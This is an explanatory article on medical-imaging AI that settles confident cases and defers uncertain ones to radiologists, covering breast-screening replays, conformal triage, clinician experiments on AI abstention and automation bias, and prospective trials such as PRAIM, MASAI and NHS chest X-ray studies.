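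The AI would have confidently dismissed one cancer that screening had found. The patient was a 52-year-old woman with calcifications that turned out to be ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The first original reader had called the breast normal, the second had called it suspicious, and arbitration led to her recall.

Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so two people would still read their mammograms more often than other women's. The time saved may be less than 38%, because the study counted examinations rather than minutes, and the deferred examinations may take longer to read. All the images came from one unit and one manufacturer's machines. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably wouldn't apply directly to countries such as the US, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

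About 19% of the recalls would have come from the AI alone. RSNA quotes Verboom as saying that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and that having radiologists review the AI's recalls may be more acceptable. This would add very little work, since 19% of 23.6 recalls per 1,000 women is about 4.5 per 1,000. Reviewing all of them would reduce the share of cases that the AI settles from 38.1% to about 37.6%, because the AI does not recall the women in most of the cases it settles.

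### When more referrals make the results worse

Deferring more cases to doctors can increase the total number of errors. Suppose a model makes 12 errors on 600 easy cases and 120 on 400 hard ones, while doctors make 30 and 80 on the same cases. The model alone makes 132 errors. If it defers only the hard cases, the total falls to 92, but if it defers everything, the total is 110 because doctors make more errors than the model on the easy cases.

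In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (2024), Konuk, Welch and colleagues used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. About 14 doctors had assessed each examination. The researchers plotted the combined errors of the model and the doctors at each level of coverage, rather than the model's errors on accepted cases alone. At its best coverage, every combination of model and doctors did better than either alone, but the results got worse beyond some number of referrals.

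The best share of cases for the model to accept depended on the confidence method, and was 60% for one method and 95% for another. At unfamiliar hospitals and with unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the combined system needed more referrals to do well. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold set on familiar data may not transfer.

Sometimes the best number of referrals is close to zero. Dvijotham and colleagues also replayed tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, where software and radiologists had read the same chest X-rays. CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial products but could not improve the two strongest. Even a very flexible deferral rule fitted directly to the test cases barely improved those two products. The products' scores did not identify a group of X-rays on which radiologists did clearly better.

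Later work has applied the same idea to other scans. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for radiologist assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, while the model was better at early scarring.

### Guarantees on hospital records

A replay can also test the certified thresholds that Learn-then-Test provides. In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues did this in February 2024 with head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, part of Mass General Brigham. They sorted scans into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups, with separate guarantees for the first two. The study measured the sorting but did not combine the AI's answers with radiologists' readings of the uncertain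 scans, so it did not measure how well the AI and radiologists would perform together.

By abstaining on 14% of scans, the method cut false positives from 233 to 8. False positives also fell from 45% to 5% of flagged scans, which implies that the number of correctly flagged scans dropped from about 285 to about 150. The abnormal scans it no longer flagged must have ended up in the uncertain group or, worse, the low-risk one.

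The guarantee for the low-risk group failed on the scans with the best labels. The researchers had set the thresholds using diagnoses from routine radiology reports, then tested them on 827 scans that a neuroradiologist with more than 30 years' experience had examined closely. With a target negative predictive value of 95%, one version of the method reached only 89.3%, so more than one in ten scans it labeled low-risk were abnormal. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the shortfall to abnormalities that the routine reports had missed.

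Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) have since tried certification on mammograms. In *TRUST*, they calculated a 99% upper bound on the cancer rate among examinations that an AI would dismiss without a radiologist reading them. During training, they repeatedly recalculated the dismissal threshold and penalised the model for giving cancers scores near or below it. They then aimed to send at least 98% of cancers to the radiologist.

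On Canadian screening data, the model dismissed 19.7% of examinations, with an upper bound of 0.70%. On a larger US and Australian collection, it dismissed 14.3%, with a bound of 1.06%. A model trained on the larger collection dismissed 13.0% of the Canadian examinations, also with a bound of 1.06%, after the researchers reset its threshold using a fifth of the Canadian cases.

These bounds are too loose for an ordinary screening programme. In the Dutch replay, double reading found cancer in 0.67% of examinations, so a random selection of women would have had a cancer rate close to the Canadian bound. The Canadian test set had a cancer rate of 2.5%, and the bound is based on one cancer among about 947 dismissed examinations. A programme would need many more examinations to certify a rate near the one observed.

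### Would radiologists have decided the same way?

The recorded decisions come from radiologists who read every examination. If an AI handled some of the examinations, the radiologists would see a different mix of cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 examinations with 100 cancers, the AI removed 6,000 examinations and 6 cancers, leaving 4,000 examinations with a cancer prevalence of 2.35% instead of 1%. Radiologists who see cancer more than twice as often may recall women more readily.

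The Dutch rule largely avoids this problem, because the AI's decision stands when it is confident that an examination shows cancer as well as when it is confident that one is normal. Cancer prevalence was 8.6 per 1,000 in the deferred group and 9.8 in the accepted group. But the deferred examinations were harder, and Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on them. The replay includes those mistakes, but it can't show whether radiologists would make more of them on a list with fewer easy cases.

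A small change in radiologists' behaviour could cancel the result. In the Dutch replay, about 19.1 of the 23.6 recalls per 1,000 came from radiologists. If they recalled 10% more women from the deferred group, the total would rise to about 25.5, above the 23.9 of ordinary double reading.

*A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) followed a replay with live use, in which radiologists' decisions changed. The replay suggested that AI could cut radiologists' workload by 43.8% without missing any cancers. When radiologists then saw the AI's assessment while reading, recall rates fell for cases labelled "green" and rose for "gray" and mixed ones. Experiments have also found that clinicians' decisions change when they know an AI has declined to answer.

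Leibig and colleagues assumed that the radiologist would accept every confident answer from the AI, including the wrong ones. In practice a radiologist might catch some of the AI's mistakes, which would improve the results, but might also ignore correct warnings. In the UK records, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, so the recorded second reading could not be treated as independent in a replay that removed the first reader.

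### Verification bias

Women whom radiologists recalled had further tests, but women whom only the AI would have recalled had no further tests at the time. The records of this second group show cancer only if it was diagnosed later. This causes verification bias, which occurs when the true diagnosis is checked mainly in patients already suspected of having the disease.

Suppose the AI would have recalled 50 women whom both readers had cleared, and ten of them had cancer at the time. Doctors diagnosed six of these cancers within two years and the other four, which were slow-growing, after that.

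| Cancers that the study counts | Cancers among the 50 women | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that the original readers found | 0 | 0% |
| Also those diagnosed within two years | 6 | 12% |
| All cancers present at screening | 10 | 20% |

The bias can make the AI look worse than it is, as in this example, or better. Counting all six later diagnoses as successes assumes that further tests at the time would have found those cancers. But the AI may have reacted to a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast, or the tumour may have been too small to find. And if the AI and the readers all miss a slow-growing cancer, the study may record a correct "normal".

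Studies also differ in which cancers they count. Leibig and colleagues left out interval cancers, so their replay could not measure whether the AI would have found cancers that both readers had missed. The Dutch replay had two years of follow-up. CoDoC's UK data had 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round, but one of its US datasets counted only cancers confirmed by biopsy within 120 days, and about 97% of the examinations had no biopsy.

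The length of follow-up probably explains much of the difference between the human results in those two datasets. Sensitivity was 67.6% for double reading in the UK and 96.7% for single readers in the US. One US reader is unlikely to have been that much better than two UK readers with arbitration. With only 120 days of follow-up in the US dataset, most cancers that a reader missed would not have been found, so the reader's sensitivity looked higher.

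Some of the women whom only an AI would recall probably have cancer. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that Norwegian reviewers, looking back at earlier mammograms, classed 20% to 30% of screen-detected and interval cancers as missed. But this figure doesn't show how many of those cancers a particular AI would have found, or how many healthy women it would have recalled.

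The tuberculosis replay largely avoided the problem because everyone in the analysis had a laboratory test for tuberculosis, whatever their X-ray showed. The ovarian study had a tissue diagnosis for every patient, but only because it was limited to women with tumours. A breast screening programme can't biopsy every healthy woman. It can extend follow-up and report the AI-only recalls separately, but it can only learn what tests would have found at the time by recalling such women in a prospective study.

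## Experiments with clinicians who are told that the AI declined

Replay studies assume that clinicians read a deferred case just as they would if the hospital had no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians did somewhat better when the AI withheld a wrong answer than when it showed one. But when it withheld an answer, they left more conditions untreated than when they worked without AI.

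### How the experiment worked

The clinicians had to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem with three common causes. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three conditions, or none. The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the true causes.

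Each clinician worked through nine cases, each with the patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For every case, they rated the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100 and chose treatments. They worked without AI on the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to use a version that withheld some of them.

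The AI scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100 for each of the 45 patients, making 135 predictions. A score above 50 meant that the condition was likely. The researchers selected 28 predictions on which the AI was right only about 10% of the time, and for these the second group saw the message "the model defers to you". Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, which were right about 91% of the time. Coverage was 79% of predictions, but only 22 of the 45 patients (49%) had no deferral.

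Clinicians in the second group also had to pass a check before continuing. They had to choose, from three options, the one stating that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed treatments

These are the results for the 28 hard predictions:

| | No AI | Wrong AI prediction shown | AI abstains |
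|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, was almost the same with abstention as without AI. With abstention, they missed more diagnoses and made fewer false ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

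The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was significant. Missed treatments were about as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, so abstention prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be the more harmful error for these patients.

Abstention looks better when all 135 predictions are counted. On the 107 that both AI groups saw, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with abstention. Combining these with the other 28, weighted by size, gives overall accuracies of roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. Missed treatments on the 107 predictions fell from 15% without AI to 11% with abstention, although that difference could be due to chance. If the conditions were equally common in both sets, the total number of missed treatments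 would have been slightly lower with abstention than without AI.

The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 69% for treatment accuracy with abstention. The researchers compared each AI condition only with the cases read without AI, so they did not test the difference between 55% and 50%. The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians might have missed more in the later cases because they were tired. But accuracy on the 107 other predictions was higher in the later cases, so tiredness is unlikely to be the main explanation.

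### Why a refusal might lead to a missed treatment

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had passed the check. With software that clears only normal films, a deferral should make a doctor more suspicious of disease. In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, 10% of all patients had disease, compared with 21% of those whose films the system left for the radiologist.

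Their other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure next to a refusal on pneumonia may settle on heart failure and give pneumonia too little thought. This could happen only when the AI hides part of its output. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. Jabbour and colleagues report that deferral in that experiment reduced the harm from wrong predictions. A follow-up could hide all three scores for some patients. If missed treatments still rose, availability bias could not be the whole explanation.

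Clinicians also rated the hard cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained than when they had no AI (1.27 versus 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 4). This difference doesn't explain why doubt would lead them to withhold treatment rather than give it.

Experience with decision support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance. The clinicians who had used one were also older and more likely to be physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so their experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

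The online survey covered nine patients and took a median of about 20 minutes, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The participants were mostly hospital physicians, not radiologists. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so about nine in ten of the withheld predictions were wrong. No hospital has a rule that accurate, and in Alshamlan's brain-tumour test, two in three withheld predictions were wrong. A real system would withhold useful predictions and show harmful ones more often than the survey did.

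### Automation bias and the missing mark

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a radiologist in a busy screening session whose AI marks nothing on a mammogram. The radiologist quickly signs the report as negative and misses a small mass that the AI also missed.

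An experiment by Taib and colleagues suggests that this is a serious risk. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. Their sensitivity on those 14 was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also searched less actively with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

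The AI's false alarms were less harmful. On the 14 mammograms where the AI marked something harmless, the radiologists' specificity was 39% with AI and 21% without. The radiologists had little experience reading with AI, and the test used one company's product, so the effects may differ in size in other departments.

Taib's AI processed every image without abstaining, and left some unmarked because it had found nothing. A product that hides a doubtful finding without a message would show the radiologist the same unmarked image. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on how AI affects mammogram reading, concludes that thresholds should account for the harm from missed prompts. An abstaining system could do this by showing an "uncertain" label on images that would otherwise carry no mark.

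### Labelling the answer as reliable or uncertain

Kim, Bahl and colleagues kept the AI's answer on the screen and told radiologists how far to rely on it. According to Hall, who covered their presentation at a radiology conference in December 2026, the software classified each mammogram as a reliable positive, a reliable negative, or an uncertain result for which radiologists should rely on their own judgement.

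Mean sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 95% with the reliability labels, although the last figure is 93% in the article's summary. Negative predictive value was 66.4%, 71.1% and 94.6%, in the same order. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ significantly.

Hall does not say how many readers or cases were included. The three sensitivities correspond to 37, 44 and 57 out of 60, which would fit a small study, such as one in which three radiologists each read 20 cancers. If so, the difference between 93% and 95% is one reading. Assuming a specificity of about 75%, the predictive values suggest that around half of the mammograms showed cancer. Bahl called for larger reader studies and for validation in varied screening populations.

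The increase from 73% to 95% is very large, but it isn't clear which label caused it. The radiologists may have searched harder when the AI was uncertain, or they may have trusted the reliable positives more. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to report results for each zone and add a group from whom the software hides its uncertain answers.

*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had described a way to set such zones. The hospital chooses minimum positive and negative predictive values, and the software finds the two score cutoffs that meet them on local data. The same four researchers wrote that paper with three others, and the reader study probably used its method.

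They applied the method to two commercial products, using 1,000 mammograms. With a target of no missed cancers among the reliable negatives, the product with the lower AUC (0.882) cleared 290 mammograms, while the one with the higher AUC (0.928) cleared 167. The larger count is nine short of the 299 error-free cases needed to certify a 1% error rate.

Radiologists were least accurate on the mammograms that the software rated as reliably negative, often flagging them as suspicious. This group contained no cancers, so every error was a false alarm. Kim and colleagues argue that a "reliable negative" label could prevent some unnecessary recalls. Their later reader study doesn't support this yet, since specificity did not change significantly.

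### When the radiologist is unsure and the AI decides

Radiologists can instead settle the clear cases themselves and let the AI decide the doubtful ones. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested this with four junior radiologists in Iran who had two to five years of experience with mammography. The test set had 600 cases, 120 of them with cancer, and each radiologist read 300. The radiologists recorded an opinion, saw the AI's marks and risk score, and could then revise their opinion. The researchers counted a rating of "incomplete assessment" or "probably benign" as uncertain.

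No radiologist actually handed a case to the AI. The researchers calculated afterwards what would have happened if the AI's verdict had replaced each uncertain reading:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 54.8% | 83.6% |
| Radiologists after seeing the AI's output | 59.0% | 82.4% |
| AI decides the uncertain readings | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| The more suspicious opinion always counts | 83.9% | 81.5% |
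| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 91.1% as the specificity of the rule that always takes the more suspicious opinion, but its results table and discussion give that figure for the rule in which the AI decides uncertain readings. The recall rates fit the table and discussion, since letting the AI decide uncertain readings lowered recalls from 18.9% to 15.9%, while taking the more suspicious opinion raised them to 25.8%.

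Much of the gain in sensitivity depends on how the researchers scored uncertain readings. In a second analysis that accounted for the uncertain ratings, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 67.3% without AI to 70.5%, which was not a significant change. Simply seeing the AI's output also raised it to 70.5%. Specificity still improved significantly, from 87.3% to 91.1%.

The researchers also left out every case that expert radiologists had rated "probably benign". Many of the remaining cases that puzzled the junior readers may therefore have been fairly clear to an expert. The results suggest that AI could help a hospital that has no expert, but they don't show that it should settle cases that experts find doubtful. Junior radiologists might also call more cases uncertain if they knew the AI would decide those cases for them.

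### How to word and show a refusal

When the model abstains, a developer can leave the screen blank, state that the model declined, give a reason, or show a probability. None of these experiments compared all four options, so developers have only indirect evidence for choosing among them.

A blank screen makes most sense when the AI rarely displays anything. If a tool issues warnings on only 1.5% of examinations, an examination without one is normal and shouldn't attract much attention. Delaying the AI's output can also help, because the first reading then can't be swayed by whether a mark is present. Vara MG delays its warning, and Conti and colleagues note that readers in the MASAI trial looked at each examination without the AI's marks before seeing them. If the AI usually marks images, however, Taib's results suggest that radiologists will treat an unmarked one as negative, much as PRAIM's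 radiologists spent less time on examinations tagged normal.

An explicit refusal prevents that confusion and makes it clear that the case needs a human decision. In Jabbour's experiment, it also kept unneeded treatments at about the level seen without AI. The main argument against it is the increase in missed treatments, but the increase may depend on how the refusal is worded and on refusing to score one condition while showing scores for others. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training could reduce the problem. Refusing the whole examination would avoid drawing attention to the remaining scores, but it would also withhold predictions that helped.

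If the software gives a reason for declining, the clinician can use it to decide what to do next. For example, if the patient moved, the radiographer can repeat the image. Medical Economics (2026) describes a proposal from MIT researchers for software that checks whether its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports. If so, it would request a specific test or recommend a specialist instead of giving advice that might be wrong. That would be more useful than declining without explanation, provided the reason is correct.

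Explanations of the network's reasoning are less dependable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, with AI advice, and with heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The heatmaps did not reliably protect the radiologists from these errors and, according to the article, could make an error more persuasive. Extra marks also take time to read. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists in Taib's study spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. It seems safest to give only reasons that staff can check, such as an unsupported view or a blurred image.

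A calibrated probability gives the clinician the most information. With the invented costs used earlier, the model defers every film with a probability of disease between 1% and 80%, so a doctor who sees only "declined" can't tell a film at 5% from one at 70%. If each patient's history, which the model has not seen, multiplies the odds of disease by ten, the first patient's probability rises to about 34% and the second's to about 96%.

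Radiologists can make some use of a graded score. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Their AUC was higher with the scores. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, the 12 radiologists also spent more time on areas with real lesions, but there was no evidence that average sensitivity, specificity or reading time changed.

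Showing scores can also make clinicians less accurate. In Jabbour's experiment, wrong predictions shown as scores from 0 to 100 lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points. The scores were rescaled so that 50 marked the cutoff, so clinicians could not read them as probabilities.

Readers' decisions may also depend on how common they believe disease to be. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, notes that readers miss disease more often when it is rarer, and asks whether they would overestimate how much prevalence rises after AI removes some examinations. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* calls for experiments in which radiologists read first without AI and then with AI removing examinations at different thresholds.

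When the AI declines, its message could therefore state how often similar deferred cases turn out to have disease. In the chest X-ray example, it might read, "No answer on this film. About one in five films like this show disease." This would correct the belief that a refusal means disease is absent, without showing a doubtful score for the individual patient. A department could calculate the figure from its own deferred cases once their diagnoses were known, but researchers would still need to test whether the message reduces missed treatments.

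## Prospective studies of AI that settles only the confident cases

A prospective study runs the AI on patients as they arrive. In breast screening, it can reduce verification bias by testing women whom only the AI would recall. Prospective studies now include three large ones of breast screening and two of chest X-rays in the British National Health Service (NHS). In all five, radiologists also read the examinations that the AI had called normal, so the evidence for leaving such examinations unread is still indirect.

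### The "normal" tag and the safety net in PRAIM

PRAIM ran at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann and colleagues analysed the results of 461,818 women. Two of the study's 119 radiologists read each woman's mammograms. Stefan Bunk, one of the study's lead authors, co-founded Vara, the company that makes the AI software.

Vara MG's "normal" tag appeared in the worklist, where radiologists could see it before they opened the images. Its "safety net" was a delayed alert that marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change the verdict or reject the alert. The other 42% of examinations had neither a tag nor an alert because the software was not confident either way.

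In the AI group of 260,739 women, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists had already flagged many of these, so the alert appeared on only 2,233. They changed their verdict on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ. Some of these early cancers would never have caused harm, so part of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

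### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

These rates are statistically adjusted, and the raw rates are quite different. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and recall was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report in that viewer. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, which listed them separately, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images together for part of the study, and because notes made in one viewer did not display well in another at consensus conferences. As a result, the group without AI had more of the examinations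 likely to show cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated each examination's probability of being in the AI group from which radiologists read it and whether it carried the "normal" tag. They then weighted each examination by its estimated probability of being in the group it was not in.

In the invented figures below, one pair of radiologists reads 10,000 examinations. Sixty of the women have cancer, none of their examinations is tagged, and the radiologists find every cancer with or without the AI.

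| | Read with AI | Weight | Read without AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 4,800 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 0.8 |
| Not tagged | 1,600 | 0.6 | 2,400 | 0.4 |

Without the weights, the AI group has 24 cancers in 6,400 examinations (3.8 per 1,000) and the other group has 36 in 3,600 (10 per 1,000), so the AI appears to do great harm. With the weights, each of the four cells counts as 960 examinations. Both groups then have a rate of 7.5 per 1,000, which correctly shows no effect.

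In PRAIM, the weighting raised the detection advantage from 0.4 to 1.0 per 1,000 and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one, presumably because teams that recalled many women also used the AI more. The researchers had to change their analysis plan because they had not foreseen the radiologists' habit. They chose the new method by testing several on simulated data, and alternative adjustments gave similar results. They also analysed a placebo intervention, which should have shown no effect, and found a difference of 0.8% (confidence interval about −10% to +12%).

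These checks are reassuring, but weighting can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. If radiologists also switched viewers because something on an image looked odd, some bias would remain.

### Cancers among the examinations tagged normal

The software tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, or 56.7% of the total. Radiologists read these too and found 45 cancers among them, about one in 5,800. A random selection of the same number of examinations would have included about 1,635 of the study's 2,881 cancers.

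The true number of cancers in the tagged group must be higher than 45, because the study's minimum follow-up of 200 days was too short to count most interval cancers. In the AI group, where the software recorded reading times, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those with no confident prediction and 99 seconds on those in the safety net.

Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the group without AI. The tag may have made them less attentive, but they recalled about the same share of women with tagged examinations in both groups (1.2% with AI and 1.1% without), which doesn't suggest careless reading. With only 45 cancers, the difference in detection could also be due to chance or to the way radiologists chose their viewer.

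Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recall 15.0% lower. The AI group would have had 20 fewer cancers detected and 1,905 fewer recalls, or about 95 recalls avoided for each cancer missed.

This scenario assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations as they did in the study, even though cancer would be more than twice as common among them. The higher detection rate also depends on the safety-net alerts, because leaving examinations unread cannot increase the number of cancers found. A programme that adopted the tag without the alerts would probably detect slightly fewer cancers than it does now.

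### Low-risk mammograms without a reader in Córdoba

Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, Spain, and colleagues compared two reading strategies in a study of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. In the AI strategy, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the software classed low-risk examinations as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The software, Transpara, rates examinations from 1 to 10. The trial's registry entry, Maimónides Biomedical Research Institute of Córdoba's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, describes a plan for radiologists to read only those scoring above 7.

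The design was paired, so each woman's mammogram also went through ordinary double reading without AI. Because both strategies covered the same women, the study avoids the selection problem in PRAIM. The double reading also meant that no woman depended on the software alone.

The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and recall from 4.8% to 5.5%. For 31,301 women, that is about 31 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the extra recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones.

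A net gain of 31 cancers could mean 31 gained and none lost, or 41 gained through AI support and 10 lost among the unread examinations. A programme considering the strategy needs to know the losses separately. The paired design can show them because the ordinary readers also read the low-risk examinations, but it cannot show cancers that both the strategy and the ordinary readers missed.

The extra detection and recalls came from standard digital mammography, where the detection rate rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles, both rates stayed about the same while workload fell by 65.5%. A programme that already uses tomosynthesis might therefore save reading time without finding more cancers.

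Radiologists also notice when an image is blurred or leaves out part of the breast, and this check is lost when no one reads the image. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues say that a programme would need automated image quality control and continuous monitoring of the AI before it left examinations unread.

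### One reader or two in MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never settled a case by itself. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that the AI group had 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers detected. That leaves about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, so the programme dropped most second readings.

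MASAI also has results on interval cancers, which PRAIM still lacks. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if it raised interval cancers by less than 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, just met that condition. The trial therefore makes a large increase unlikely, but does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

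Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These rates imply that the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening (338 versus 262) but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening round, and others might never have caused symptoms. All of them raise the measured sensitivity, so the interval cancer rate is the more cautious measure of benefit.

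The three studies tested different degrees of automation:

| | PRAIM | Córdoba | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Radiologists chose, then weighting | Same women, both strategies | Random assignment |
| Human reading of low-risk examinations | Two radiologists | None in the AI strategy, two in the ordinary one | Usually one radiologist |
| Reduction in reading | 56.7%, calculated only | 63.6% | 44% |
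| Cancers detected per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 7.3 and 6.3 | About 6.4 and 5.0 |

MASAI has the strongest design but provides the least evidence about examinations that no person reads. It shows that one reader can be enough for most women, but that reader may catch an AI mistake that nobody would otherwise catch.

### Chest X-rays and the choice of denominator

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial of Annalise's chest X-ray software at five NHS hospital sites. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult X-rays (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed cases in which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them lesions that were subtle or partly hidden by other structures.

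The study estimated a miss rate of 0.05% by dividing the 31 misses by all 63,083 X-rays. But the software can miss disease only on an X-ray it calls normal. Among those 12,422 X-rays, the miss rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. This rate is the selective risk for clinically significant disease, and it matters to a patient whose X-ray nobody will read.

A hospital can use the 0.05% figure to estimate how many misses to expect in a year. The figure is misleading as a measure of safety, because it can stay low when the software clears very few films. If the software had cleared only 1,000 films and got the same 31 wrong, the rate would still be 0.05%, but 3.1% of the cleared patients would have had a significant miss.

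Even 0.25% may be too low, because the experts reviewed only films on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, so findings that both had missed went uncounted. Chance adds further uncertainty, since 31 misses among 12,422 films gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 0.34%.

The negative predictive value sounds much worse, at 94%, because about 750 of the cleared films conflicted with the label taken from the radiologist's report. But a language-processing program had extracted these labels, and the experts excluded 412 labelling errors. Many findings in a report also make no difference to treatment. The software cleared only 35% of the normal films, so radiologists would still have to read most of them.

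Two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals, have used a similar label in patient care. Somerset began using Behold.ai's chest X-ray software, red dot, in December 2022, and Calderdale and Huddersfield followed in March 2023. The software scores X-rays requested by family doctors, labels those with the lowest scores "high confidence normal" and writes a report for them. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) covers six weeks of this use. All five authors list Behold.ai as an affiliation.

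The software's makers had set a separate threshold for each trust, using about 1,000 local X-rays collected before the software went live. For the study, the researchers adjusted the thresholds afterwards so that 20% of X-rays would get the label. The results therefore apply to the adjusted thresholds, not the ones the trusts were using.

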